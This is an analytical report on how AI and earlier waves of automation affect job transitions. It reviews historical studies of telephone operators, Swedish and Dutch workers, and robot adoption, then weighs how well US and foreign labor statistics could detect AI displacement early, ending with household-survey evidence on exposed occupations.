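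Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), used the fact that cities switched to dial service at different times, often for reasons unrelated to their labor markets. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. The researchers dated the switches from company archives and some 26,000 newspaper pages, then used census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not.

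The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched to dial service. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 points and as typists and secretaries by 0.5. Feigenbaum and Gross found no change in the share of all young women who had a job. The margin of error on that estimate is about 0.8 points, and the lost operator jobs had employed 0.7 percent of all young women, so the estimate alone can't rule out that none of those jobs were replaced. The rise in the other occupations makes the finding of no change more convincing.

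Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, including those who changed their names when they married. Operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely than operators in other cities to still be operators ten years later. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among those still working, the share who had moved to a lower-paying occupation was about 10 points higher.

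A count of operators would have given no warning, because their numbers were still growing in the years before automation. The census takes place only every ten years, so it can't show whether companies began to cut permanent hiring shortly beforehand. They could have done so, since preparing an exchange took two to three years and up to 40 percent of operators left each year. At that rate, an exchange with 100 operators and no replacements would have had about 22 left after three years, roughly the cut that AT&T expected in large cities. But someone had to connect calls until the last day, so a company that wanted to avoid layoffs would have had to keep recruiting, perhaps hiring temporary operators. In that case, even monthly hiring figures might have looked normal.

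Advance warning of the switch to dial telephones was available from other sources. Telephone companies needed regulatory approval, new directories and a dial telephone for every subscriber, and local newspapers covered the switch because customers had to know when to start dialing. Records of what happened to the operators came later. A 1933 survey by the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor, cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, covered 78 operators a year after they had lost their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18, and 33 had found work in other industries, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

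### Declining occupations in Sweden

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) covers a broader set of occupations over a longer period. The researchers used American government handbooks to find occupations that had shrunk by at least a quarter since the mid-1980s, then identified Swedish workers who held those jobs in 1985. Because Swedish administrative records cover the whole population, the researchers could compare these workers with others of the same age, sex, education, income and location, and follow both groups until 2013.

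Workers in the declining occupations lost about 5 percent of their total earnings over the period and 2 percent of their time in work. Compared with people in similar occupations and industries, they lost about 2 percent of their earnings and 1 percent of their time in work. The lowest-paid third within each occupation lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost working time and retraining for just under a tenth. Some middle-aged workers also retired slightly early.

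Two percent of 28 years is a little over six months, and the average worker spent roughly two extra months unemployed over a career. Monthly unemployment figures could not have shown an increase that small. Many workers had instead left their original occupation by 2013. Edin and colleagues point out that employers can manage this kind of decline through retirement and reduced hiring, so that workers change jobs without a break in employment. But they measured totals over the whole period, so their results don't show whether hiring fell before departures rose.

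The Swedish study contains one piece of evidence that a warning was possible. Job forecasts that the American government published in 1986 were strongly correlated with later changes in Swedish employment. Simply forecasting which occupations were likely to shrink thus provided useful information long before the transitions were complete.

### Dutch firms that automate

The studies of routine jobs and Swedish occupations both start from occupations that shrank. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from records of how much Dutch companies in the private non-financial sector spent on automation. Firms tend to buy automation in occasional large purchases. Using purchases from 2000 to 2016, the study compares how workers fared before and after a purchase with how workers elsewhere fared at the same time.

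Existing workers were more likely to leave their employer after an automation spike. Over five years, the average worker lost wages worth 10 percent of one year's pay. Bessen and colleagues found little change in wage rates, so most of the loss must have come from time out of work. Benefits replaced only part of it. Older workers and those with long service bore most of the losses. Firms' spending on computers had no such effect.

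The increase in departures was modest. BenefitsPRO's *Higher skilled workers more likely to leave when firms automate* (2019), a trade-press account of an early draft, puts it at 8.5 percent of established workers and 7.2 percent of recent hires after five years. These are presumably departures beyond normal turnover, which is far higher over five years. The effects also built up more gradually than those of mass layoffs.

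*Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020), a companion study, found that firms that automate grow faster than firms that don't, but that their employment growth slows markedly around the time they buy the technology. An official who compared automating firms only with other firms could easily have missed this slowdown, which shows up only in a comparison with the firms' own earlier growth.

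### Robots and promotions

Automation can also harm workers who never lose a job, by making it harder to move up to a better one. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 18 million American résumés from 2000 to 2017 to trace moves between occupations, and combines these with wages to estimate each occupation's "career value". This is the lifetime earnings a worker in that occupation can expect, taking into account the chance of moving to a better-paid one. A construction foreman may have a higher career value than someone who earns slightly more in a job that offers no path to better-paid work.

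Between 2000 and 2016, rising wages added about $16,100 to the average career value, and worsening prospects of promotion took away $12,500. To estimate how robots affected career values, Petrova and colleagues compared areas whose industries use robots heavily with other areas. They used robot adoption in Europe to predict adoption in the United States, to keep local American conditions from distorting the result. One extra robot per 1,000 workers lowered career values by about 1.5 percent. Roughly two-thirds of the decline came from lower wages and one-third from fewer moves into better-paid occupations.

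The unemployment rate and average wages can both miss this loss of upward moves, and Petrova and colleagues suggest that governments track such moves to spot disruption from AI early. Their own measure would be slow, though, because it counts moves over five years. The figure for workers starting in 2026 would not be complete until 2031. A shorter window would give earlier figures, but they would be noisier because promotions are infrequent.

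### Why some episodes show departures and others missing hires

The studies disagree partly because they count different people. The Dutch study follows people who already work at a firm, so it can detect extra departures but not applicants the firm never hired. The American study of routine jobs doesn't count a machinist who moves from one factory to another as leaving routine work. If a wave of automation pushed machinists from one factory to the next and also reduced the recruitment of school leavers, the Dutch method would correctly show more departures and the American method would correctly show fewer hires.

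Young people bore most of the decline in routine work, but Petrova and colleagues found the greatest harm among workers with 6 to 20 years of experience. This is because people who never get a first job have no career path on a résumé.

The rest comes mostly from how fast the jobs disappeared. Manual routine employment fell by 40 percent over about 33 years, or roughly 1.5 percent a year. Even between 2007 and 2012, it fell by about 3.5 percent a year. Ordinary turnover is much higher than that, so employers could shrink these occupations by leaving some vacancies unfilled. The exchange that replaced most of its operators in a day could not do this. Gradual decline therefore shows up in hiring, and departures change too when the decline is sudden.

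Older telephone operators fared worse than younger ones because the growing occupations mostly recruited young women, and a 40-year-old operator had more to lose by starting again. Operators who were in their late teens when their city automated its exchanges took other jobs.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

All of this evidence comes from researchers who already knew the outcome. They could choose the late 1970s as the baseline for manual routine jobs because they knew that the decline began around 1980. Edin and colleagues could identify the Swedish workers in declining occupations because those occupations had already declined. Studies that start from occupations that shrank also can't show how often the same signs appeared in occupations that later recovered, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. This is less of a problem for the Dutch study, which starts from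 purchases of automation, regardless of what happened next.

A government watching for AI displacement has one advantage over one watching factories in 1980. Researchers have already scored occupations by their exposure to AI, whereas nobody classified jobs as routine until long after routine jobs had begun to decline. The scores may turn out to be wrong, but officials can use them from the start to choose which occupations to compare.

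AI also affects different occupations, and this may be the most important difference for workers. In two of these episodes, people turned to office work. Young women who might otherwise have become operators took typing and secretarial jobs, and unemployed factory workers moved into office and sales jobs. Much of that office work is now highly exposed to AI. If past patterns held, people leaving exposed jobs would look for work in other exposed jobs, and they might take longer to find it. The timing of automation may also matter. Feigenbaum and Gross found signs that other work was less likely to make up for the lost operator jobs in cities where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

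AT&T had 32 percent of its telephones on dial by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and it didn't finish until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the company took nearly a century to automate with a technology that dates from the 1880s. AI software could spread faster because it needs no new wiring or telephone sets, and thousands of employers can subscribe to the same product in the same month. But Feigenbaum and Gross note that local operators' jobs disappeared more abruptly than most jobs at risk from automation today are likely to.

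So far, displacement by AI looks gradual. The Dallas Fed's figures for young workers in the most exposed occupations imply a decline of about 2 percent a year, close to the long-run pace for manual routine jobs. Employers can manage a decline of that size by hiring less, so it would show up in records of who enters an occupation. If employers cut jobs faster than ordinary turnover could absorb, officials would have little time to act on the transition data.

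## What official statistics record, how late and how accurately

Employers who automate gradually tend to do it by hiring less. The most useful official record would therefore show who enters each occupation every month, for most of the workforce, but no American source does this. Unemployment insurance records cover about 95 percent of nonfarm jobs, and the Census Bureau uses them to follow workers from one employer to the next, but most states don't collect each worker's occupation. Surveys record occupation, but they reach so few people that estimates of a single occupation's monthly flows are mostly noise.

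The table lists the main sources as they stood in 2026. The Census Bureau produces the Job-to-Job Flows and conducts the household interviews, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is responsible for most of the rest.

| Source | Size | What it shows | Occupation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | 60,000 households a month, of which roughly two-thirds respond | All the main kinds of move | Yes | 3 weeks |
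| CPS annual supplement | CPS households and some extra ones | Last year's main job and the current one | Yes | About 6 months |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | 21,000 businesses a month | Hires, quits and layoffs | No | About 6 weeks |
| Job-to-Job Flows | Nearly all jobs with unemployment insurance | Moves between employers | No | 4 to 6 months or more |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | 374,000 workplaces a year | Number of jobs, but no moves | Yes | About a year |
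| Displaced Worker Survey | CPS households, every two years | Losses of long-held jobs | Yes | 8 months to 3½ years |

### The Current Population Survey

The CPS is the only one of these sources that records both a worker's occupation and what happens to the worker from month to month. Interviewers visit or phone each address for four months in a row, stop for eight, and return for four more. They ask about the week containing the 12th of the month. BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported the October results on November 6, about three weeks after the week the survey covered.

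Researchers find job changes by matching a person's answers in consecutive months. Each month a quarter of the addresses finish a run of four interviews, so at most three-quarters of the people surveyed can also appear in the next month's survey. People who move house drop out as well, because interviewers return to the address rather than follow the person. Fujita, Moscarini and Postel-Vinay (2021), in *Measuring Employer-to-Employer Reallocation*, found that losing these people has a negligible effect on measured job changes, since most people move house for reasons unrelated to work.

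Each spring, interviewers also ask people about the longest job they held in the previous calendar year. Comparing that job with the current one gives a yearly measure of occupational switching without any matching, but it misses some switches. A clerk who becomes a care worker in September 2026 should appear as a switcher in the spring 2027 interviews, and the Census Bureau will probably release those results about a year after the move. If the clerk switches in May 2026 instead, the comparison never shows it, because the clerk has not yet moved at the 2026 interview, and by the 2027 interview care work is both the current job and the longest job of the previous year.

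The CPS has become less precise. BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) notes that the sample is the same size as in 1981, although the population has grown by 61 percent. The report still gives the sample as 60,000 households, although BLS had planned to cut 5,000 from 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Jobs Household Survey Size to Be Cut Amid Budget Constraints* (2024). The response rate also fell from 87 percent in 2015 to 69 percent in 2025, according to GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago, so a net change of fewer than 50 responses can move the unemployment rate by a tenth of a percentage point. BLS could once detect a change of 0.18 points in the rate from one month to the next, but now needs two months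 of data.

The government shutdown in the fall of 2025 damaged the record of job moves more than it damaged most other statistics. The Census Bureau did not collect the October survey. A move shows up only when two consecutive months can be compared, so the record has no matched moves from September to October or from October to November. October 2026 also can't be compared with the same month a year earlier. The response rate in November 2025 was 64 percent, which Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* describes as the lowest in recent history.

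By February 2026 the response rate was back on its earlier downward trend, but the recovery may not last. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026), an Atlanta Fed analysis, splits households by when they joined the survey. Those that joined before the shutdown were responding at unusually high rates, while nearly all the groups that joined afterwards were below trend. The last of the earlier households leave the sample by January 2027.

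Whether low response rates distort the results is less clear. GAO found that studies of the years through 2021 detected little effect on the unemployment rate, and that no study had covered later years. Miller and Pitts cite research showing that people who were unemployed or outside the labor force were more likely to miss later interviews. This probably distorts transition rates more than the unemployment rate, because measuring a transition requires the same person to respond twice. If unemployed people who find work become harder to reach, the measured job-finding rate will be too low.

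Head counts from the survey also shift abruptly when the Census Bureau updates its population estimates. The January 2026 update cut the estimated number of employed people by 1.4 million, according to BLS's *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*. An official who compared the number of clerks in December and January might have mistaken part of this correction for job losses. Transition rates are much less affected, because they are calculated from the same people in both months.

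### Missing answers about employers

Since 1994, CPS interviewers have been able to identify job-to-job moves directly. If someone was employed last month and is employed now, the interviewer reads out last month's employer and asks whether the person still works there. Economists count each "no" as a job-to-job move and divide the total by the number of people employed in the earlier month.

One person usually answers for the whole household, and it need not be the same person each month. A roommate could therefore learn from the interviewer where someone worked, so in 2008 and 2009 the Census Bureau phased in a policy that let respondents keep their answers from other household members. If a respondent chose this and someone else answered the next month, the interviewer could not read out the employer's name, and the answer was missing. Missing answers had already jumped in January 2007,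 when the bureau introduced new interviewing software.

Even a few missing answers can distort the measured rate of job-to-job moves, because such moves are rare. Suppose 990 of 1,000 workers answer and 20 of them have changed employers, a rate of about 2 percent. If the other ten have all changed employers too, the true rate is 3 percent. Leaving the ten out of the calculation amounts to assuming that they moved as often as those who answered.

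Fujita and colleagues found that workers whose answers were missing changed employers more often than those who answered. When the number of missing answers jumped, the share of respondents who reported a move fell, and the size of that fall indicates how many movers were missing. Suppose 25 of every 1,000 workers change employers each month, and a new policy causes 100 answers to go missing. If 18 of the remaining 900 workers report a move, the measured rate drops from 2.5 to 2 percent. Unless the true rate also fell that month, the other seven movers must be among the 100 missing workers, whose rate is therefore 7 percent.

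The researchers estimated the bias separately according to who had answered for the worker in each month, allowing for the worker's age, education, industry and other characteristics. They then used the results to fill in the missing answers with estimates. Characteristics such as age and education mattered little, according to the Philadelphia Fed's summary. Reweighting the sample by age or education, a common remedy for missing answers, would therefore have left most of the error in place.

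The standard series, which lacked this correction, fell steeply from early 2007 and never recovered. Economists took it as evidence that Americans had become less likely to change employers. In the imputed series, moves between employers peak in early 2008, as they do in administrative records. They then fall about half as far in the recession as in the standard series and recover fully by 2016. In the version published in 2024, Fujita and colleagues find no downward trend after 2000.

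This episode is worrying for anyone who hopes to use job-to-job moves as an early warning. The uncorrected series began to plunge about a year before the recession, but much of that early fall came from changes in how the Census Bureau conducted interviews. Those changes made the series look like a better leading indicator than it was. In the spring of 2020 the error ran the other way. More people were at home to answer for themselves, so fewer answers were missing, and the uncorrected series understated how far job-to-job moves had collapsed.

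The imputed series is clearly better, but it depends on the missing workers still differing from the others as they did around 2008, which nobody can check directly. If the people who have stopped answering since the 2025 shutdown differ in some other way, the correction could be too large or too small.

### False occupational switches

The false job changes in the CPS before 1994 arose when coders turned each month's description of a person's work into an occupation code. A bookkeeper who said "I do the accounts" in March and "I work in the office" in April could be recorded as a general clerk in April without having changed jobs. In a small validation study that Fujita and colleagues cite, coders who didn't know that two records described the same person got the occupation wrong about half the time.

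The question about last month's employer was meant to prevent false occupation switches. If a worker still has the same employer, the interviewer reads back last month's description of the work and asks whether it is still correct. If it is, the old code carries over. Otherwise, coders assign a new one. Fujita and colleagues (2023) report in an appendix that about 3 percent of workers appear to switch occupations each month when the earlier answers carry over, compared with about 30 percent when coders start afresh. Most of the switches recorded when coders start afresh must therefore be false.

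When the answer about the employer is missing, coders also classify the worker's occupation again. So as missing answers rose after 2007, the measured rate of occupational switching rose with them. Suppose the measured rate is 3 percent for workers with an answer and 30 percent for those without. The overall rate is then about 3.5 percent if 2 percent of answers are missing and 5.7 percent if 10 percent are missing, even if workers change occupations no more often.

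Missing answers thus lower the measured number of job-to-job moves and raise the measured number of occupational switches. An official might well take that combination as a sign that AI is changing the duties of workers who stay with their employers, so the official would first need to check how many answers were missing. Researchers can avoid most of the false switches by using only people with a valid answer about their employer, but this also discards many of the people who moved.

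Some errors remain even when every answer is valid. People who change employers always have their occupation coded again, so an accountant who does the same work at a new firm may appear to have switched occupations. Confirming last month's answer can also hide real change. A paralegal whose drafting work gradually shifts to software might agree every month that the description is still correct and never be counted as having made an activity switch.

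Broad occupational groups reduce the problem of miscoded occupations, because most mistakes are probably between similar jobs. This is one reason the study of routine work by Cortes and colleagues, which uses four kinds of occupation, is more reliable than a transition matrix with hundreds of occupations would have been. But AI exposure can differ a lot between similar jobs, so broad groups also blur differences that matter for monitoring AI displacement.

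### How few moves the survey catches

The CPS covers nearly 50,000 employed people a month, one for every 3,500 of the more than 160 million Americans in work. About 4 percent of workers are in Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group, or 2,000 people in a sample of 50,000. If 1.9 percent of them change employers in a month, the survey records 38 moves.

A count like this varies by chance by roughly its square root, which is about six moves. The usual 95 percent margin of error is about twice that, or 12 moves, so the survey could easily record anywhere from 26 to 50 moves, a rate of 1.3 to 2.5 percent, when the true rate hasn't changed. That margin is about a third of the estimate. In practice the share is somewhat larger, because only people whom interviewers also reached the month before can report a change of employer, which leaves at most 1,500 people and about 28 moves.

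Pooling several months makes the estimate more precise but less current. The table uses the higher figure of 38 moves a month. The last column shows how far the rate would have to fall between two periods of the same length before the fall could be distinguished from chance.

| Months pooled | Moves recorded | Margin of error | Average age of the data at publication | Fall needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
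| 1 | 38 | 32% | 3 weeks | 45% |
| 3 | 114 | 18% | 7 weeks | 26% |
| 12 | 456 | 9% | 6 months | 13% |
| 24 | 912 | 6% | 12 months | 9% |

If the rate suddenly dropped by a fifth and stayed there, a comparison of single months would usually miss it. The fall in the 12-month average would take about eight months to pass the 13 percent threshold, and the chance of detecting the drop would then be only about even. A steady decline of 5 percent a year would take about three years to stand out. In the simple model, unemployment gets halfway to its new level in three months.

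Analysts could also pool occupations instead of months. The most exposed quarter of all workers would include 12,500 people in the sample and nearly 240 moves in a single month, giving a margin of error of 13 percent. But if AI is affecting only the most exposed 4 percent of workers, including the others would dilute the change to about a sixth of its size, so pooling occupations would help little.

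Monthly CPS data can't answer narrower questions. If people aged 20 to 24 make up 9 percent of the most exposed group, the same as their share of the labor force, the CPS includes about 180 of them, and at the average rate three or four would change employers in a month. Splitting the 38 moves across ten destinations, as a transition matrix requires, would leave an average of about four in each cell. The CPS can show a large change among exposed workers over a year or two, but it isn't suited to detecting a small change early.

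### What employers report

JOLTS surveys businesses about hires, quits and layoffs, so it measures the slowdown in hiring that displacement would probably cause first. It doesn't record who was hired, where they came from or what their occupation is. If 100 of the 1,000 people an industry hires each month are clerks, halving clerk hiring reduces the total by only 5 percent.

JOLTS has a lower response rate than the CPS. The JOLTS rate fell from 68 percent in April 2014 to 33 percent in 2024, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. BLS says businesses have 11 to 17 working days to respond for the first estimate and about 45 days for the final one, so the first figures can change noticeably. When BLS (2026) published the January 2026 results on March 13, it also cut its estimate of December layoffs by 96,000, or about 5 percent, to 1.7 million, partly because of an annual revision.

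JOLTS figures for one month normally come out at about the same time as the next month's unemployment rate, so they can give warning only if hiring changes at least a month before unemployment does. BLS has stopped producing monthly JOLTS estimates for states and now plans to publish them once a year, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. That will make local hiring slumps harder to spot.

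OEWS has the occupational detail that JOLTS lacks. Twice a year, BLS and the states survey about 187,000 workplaces on how many people they employ in each occupation. Managers probably classify jobs more accurately than workers do, as the appendix to *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* points out. But OEWS counts jobs and doesn't follow people, so if the number of paralegals falls, it can't show whether more of them left or firms hired fewer.

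OEWS is also slow to reflect a sudden change, because each release combines six rounds of data collected over three years. If employers cut an occupation by 12 percent just before the latest round, and all six rounds counted equally, the published figure would fall by only 2 percent. BLS uses a statistical model instead of a simple average, which may reduce the lag, but it did not design the survey to track change over time. The survey also excludes the self-employed, so it misses freelance translators who lose clients to software. BLS is leading a revision of the occupational codes for 2028, which could create a break in the series while researchers are trying to measure the effects of AI.

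### Wage records

The Job-to-Job Flows have the coverage that the surveys lack. Every quarter, employers report each worker's pay to their state for unemployment insurance, and the Census Bureau links these reports. If most of a worker's pay comes from one employer in the winter and from another in the spring, the linked records show a move and the industry and location of both employers. The dataset contains millions of moves, so sampling error is not a concern.

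The records contain quarterly pay, not the dates on which jobs began and ended. Someone who leaves a bank on February 3 and joins a hospital on April 20 is out of work for 11 weeks but has pay from both employers in back-to-back quarters, just like someone who changed jobs over a weekend. The Census Bureau separates moves within a quarter from moves across two quarters, which only partly solves the problem. Some moves in the Job-to-Job Flows therefore include short spells of unemployment that the monthly CPS might have caught.

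Wage records are also slow to arrive. BLS publishes job counts from the same insurance system five months after the end of each quarter, and Equitable Growth estimated a lag of four to six months for the linked Census records. Some related products take much longer. The Census Bureau did not add 2024 data to its statistics on where workers live and work until November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026).

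For studying AI, the records' lack of occupation data is a worse problem than their delay. They can show that fewer people are moving from banks to insurers, but not whether the decline is among analysts or cashiers. Researchers have to rely on industry, a crude guide to AI exposure because almost every industry employs people in both exposed and unexposed jobs.

### The Displaced Worker Survey

The Displaced Worker Survey asks CPS households about jobs they lost in the previous three calendar years, including the occupation. It is the closest thing to an official count of displacement, but its main results cover only people who had held the lost job for at least three years, which excludes most young workers.

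The data are also very late. BLS's *Worker Displacement* (2024) came out on August 29, 2024, and covered January 2021 to December 2023, so the most recent job losses were eight months old and the oldest more than three and a half years. The next round, in January 2026, covered 2023 to 2025.

The sample is also small. The 2024 release estimated that 2.6 million long-tenured workers had lost their jobs over the three years. Each respondent represents 3,500 people, so that estimate rests on about 740 respondents. If 4 percent of them came from the most exposed occupations, about 30 people would represent all the long-tenured workers in the country who lost jobs in those occupations.

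Future rounds depend on funding from other agencies, and money is scarce throughout the system. BLS has asked Congress for $668 million for 2027, down from $708.5 million in 2026, and its staff has fallen from 2,019 in 2025 to 1,773. It intends to prioritize data required by law and its principal economic indicators, which include the CPS but not JOLTS. It also plans to suspend work on a new National Longitudinal Survey that would have followed a group of young people into their careers.

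### Other countries

Official statistics in the Nordic countries combine near-complete coverage with occupational detail. Statistical offices there use personal identity numbers to link tax, employment and education records for almost the whole population, which let Edin and colleagues follow Swedish workers for 28 years. Norwegian employers report every employee each month, including an occupation code, through a single system that the tax, welfare and statistics authorities share.

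Suppose Norway has 2.9 million employees and the same proportions as in the American example. The most exposed group would contain about 116,000 people, and 2,200 of them would change employers each month. Chance alone would still move that number by about 4 percent in either direction, but matching that precision with the CPS would take nearly five years of pooled data. Registers could miss activity switches, because an employer may enter an occupation code when it hires someone and never update it. Sweden's occupational data are annual and take longer to appear.

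Britain has the same gap as the United States, although its administrative data arrive sooner. Payroll tax records give monthly counts of employees, and of people joining and leaving payrolls, within weeks, but they don't include occupation. The Labour Force Survey records occupation and follows the same households for five quarters, but fewer than one in five households were responding by 2023. The Office for National Statistics suspended its main estimates from the survey that October and resumed them in February 2024. In 2022 it also found that it had miscoded some occupations after adopting a new classification.

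BLS argues, citing the experience of Britain, Germany and Canada, that it should test its planned online CPS questionnaire alongside the existing interviews before relying on it. People may answer a question differently on a screen than to an interviewer. If the wording led more of them to report looking for work, unemployment would appear to rise for no economic reason.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, uses national labor force surveys to estimate how many people move between employment, unemployment and inactivity in EU member countries each quarter. It publishes the estimates some months after the quarter ends. Researchers can use them to compare job-finding rates between countries such as Spain and the Netherlands, which they can't do with the American sources. But the standard tables don't break the moves down by occupation, so researchers can't tell from them whether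 people in jobs exposed to AI are faring worse than others. To examine this, they have to apply for the underlying survey records.

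## Household-survey evidence on AI and job transitions

The Current Population Survey is too small to track a single occupation from month to month, but several years of its data can be used to compare workers whose jobs AI could do with everyone else. By May 2026, the two groups were faring differently. Unemployed people from the most exposed occupations had become less likely to find work, and employed people in those occupations were changing employers less often, but job loss had barely risen. Other researchers used the same survey and found little sign that the country's mix of jobs was changing unusually fast. Both results are probably right, because an occupation can become much harder to get into long before its share of all jobs changes noticeably.

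### Scoring workers for exposure and adoption

In the most detailed of these studies, Ahn and Carollo gave every worker in the survey two scores. The exposure score depends on the worker's occupation and stays the same over time. The adoption score depends on the industry and changes as more job advertisements ask for AI skills. A bookkeeper at a bank and a bookkeeper at a restaurant therefore have the same exposure score but very different adoption scores.

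The table shows the four groups they formed from exposure alone. The last column gives the change in each group's unemployment rate from the end of 2022 to May 2026.

| Share of tasks exposed to AI | Share of labor force | Typical occupations | Rise in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 34% | Cashiers, cooks, construction laborers | 0.4 points |
| 25–50% | 43% | Truck drivers, nurses, schoolteachers | 0.4 points |
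| 50–75% | 19% | Secretaries, accountants, customer service staff | 0.6 points |
| 75% or more | 4% | Software developers, bookkeeping clerks, data entry keyers | 1.4 points |

The cutoffs are shares of tasks, not of workers, so the groups differ greatly in size. The top group contains only about 20 occupations, including both well-paid software developers and billing clerks.

Unemployed people get the scores of their last job. About 10 percent have no usable occupation on record, so Ahn and Carollo looked for one in the same person's other interviews. About 5 percent of the unemployed still had no score, nearly all of them new entrants to the labor force, and the main results omit them. In an alternative version, they get the average scores of people with similar demographics and education who worked in only one month of the survey. A computer science graduate who has never had a job would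 be scored like other young graduates who worked that little, whose jobs may be in restaurants more often than in programming.

These unscored people account for about 0.2 points of the 0.7-point rise in national unemployment over the period. The most exposed group accounts for less than 0.06 points, because it is only 4 percent of the labor force. When Ahn and Carollo include the new entrants, unemployment in the least exposed group rises by 0.9 points instead of 0.4. Some of the apparent rise in unemployment among cashiers and cooks may therefore be among people who have no occupation yet.

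### Less hiring and more new duties

When the economy weakens, unemployment usually rises more among workers with low exposure to AI than among those with high exposure. This time it rose most among the most exposed workers. Ahn and Carollo interpret this reversal as a sign that something specific to exposed jobs, such as language models, is contributing to the rise.

They attribute most of the rise to hiring. The top group's job-finding rate fell persistently after late 2022, and by more than any other group's. But the sample is small. Each month the group probably includes about 50 unemployed people whom interviewers also reach the following month, so even a 12-month average of its job-finding rate could be off by three or four percentage points.

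A larger group shows the same pattern. Ahn and Carollo also split workers by whether their exposure to AI and their industry's adoption of it were above or below the 2025 averages. About 24 percent of the labor force, including lawyers, insurance agents and management analysts, was above average on both, and this group's unemployment rate rose by slightly under one percentage point. The rate rose by about half a point for workers with high exposure in low-adoption industries, and by 0.4 points for workers who were below average on both. Job finding also fell further for exposed workers in high-adoption industries than for exposed workers elsewhere. One would expect this if employers' use of AI were holding back hiring.

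The threshold for high adoption was fixed at the 2025 average, but adoption rose sharply in 2024 and 2025, so some industries must have moved into the high-adoption group over time. The group therefore included somewhat different workers in 2026 than in 2022, and the workers added could explain some of the change in its unemployment rate.

Ahn and Carollo report that job-loss rates edged up among exposed workers in 2025 and 2026 but did not differ much across groups. For workers with high exposure and high adoption, the average rate is only 0.7 percent a month, so a small increase has a large effect on unemployment. If that rate stayed the same, the group's job-finding rate would have to fall from 22.9 to about 17 percent to raise its unemployment rate by one point. If the job-loss rate rose to 0.8 percent, a fall to about 19 percent would be enough. A change of a tenth of a point is hard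 to see on a chart that runs from 0 to 4 percent.

Some direct evidence points to more layoffs. The share of permanent job losers who had high AI exposure and worked in high-adoption industries was 7.6 percentage points higher in 2025–2026 than in 2022, and the increase was larger among college graduates aged 55 to 64. Some of the increase must come from industries crossing the threshold for high adoption, but probably not all of it. Hiring still seems to matter more than layoffs, though by a smaller margin than Ahn and Carollo's summary suggests.

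The makeup of the unemployed from the most exposed occupations has also changed. Between 2012–2019 and 2023–2026, the share of college graduates among them rose by 23 percentage points, compared with 3 points in the least exposed group. The share of women fell by 13 points. Since the most exposed group consists largely of software developers and clerks, these shifts suggest that developers account for much of the rise. The shifts could also reflect a change in who works in these occupations, because the number of clerks was already shrinking.

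Job-to-job moves fell in every group, and most among the most exposed workers. They began to recover for workers as a whole in the second half of 2025 but kept falling for the most exposed group. Ahn and Carollo found that workers in more exposed occupations still got larger raises than others when they changed employers, although the estimate is imprecise. This suggests that a shortage of job offers explains the decline better than workers leaving for lower pay does. In high-adoption industries, however, the extra gain from changing employers shrank.

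Activity switches, or changes in a worker's main duties, moved in the opposite direction. All four groups reported them at similar rates through 2024, but from about 2025 the rate rose noticeably faster in the most exposed group. Ahn and Carollo conclude that firms have been reorganizing work inside existing jobs while hiring fewer people from outside.

The new duties don't seem to have brought better pay. Before language models, hourly wages grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster for workers whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. Since then, they have grown about 0.4 points faster. The same comparison for adoption shows a drop from 1.8 points to about 0.3.

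Ahn and Carollo also estimated market tightness, the number of vacancies per unemployed worker. No official source counts vacancies by occupation, so they used online job ads to divide the openings that employers report by industry among occupations. Tightness has largely returned to its pre-pandemic level for workers with low exposure to AI, but has been below that level since 2023 for workers with high exposure. A general slowdown in hiring would not easily produce that gap, although a slump concentrated in technology and finance could.

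### The estimate for the whole economy

Ahn and Carollo used these flows to estimate how much AI has raised the *natural rate of unemployment*, the rate that would remain after temporary ups and downs fade.

1. For each of the four groups defined by exposure and adoption, they split the monthly job-finding and job-loss rates into a slow trend, a cycle and noise. They left out March 2020 to December 2021, when the pandemic distorted everything.
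2. They put the two trends into the formula s / (s + f), which gives a natural rate for each group.
3. They averaged the four rates, weighting each group by its share of the labor force.
4. They repeated the calculation with one group's rate held at its December 2022 level. The difference is that group's contribution.

The natural rate of unemployment rose by about 0.2 percentage points between the end of 2022 and mid-2026, or roughly 340,000 people. Workers with high exposure and high adoption contributed 0.12 points, and those with high exposure and low adoption contributed 0.05. Another 0.05 came from workers low on both measures, which Ahn and Carollo attribute to other causes such as immigration.

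Because this group makes up 24 percent of the labor force, its contribution of 0.12 points means that its own natural rate rose by about half a point. Its actual unemployment rate rose by nearly a full point, so about half of the increase is temporary in the model.

The estimates are highly uncertain. Even with 68 percent intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95 percent ones, Ahn and Carollo call the result only an upside risk. They also fixed the length of the business cycle at three years. Hiring had been weak for about three and a half years by May 2026, so the model could easily classify a long slump as a permanent change.

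Their other method starts from the idea that unemployment is higher when job seekers and vacancies are in different places. If one group's chances of finding work fall while another's hold up, the spread between people's chances widens. Under some standard simplifications, the extra unemployment is:

change in unemployment ≈ U / (α × f × √(2π)) × change in spread

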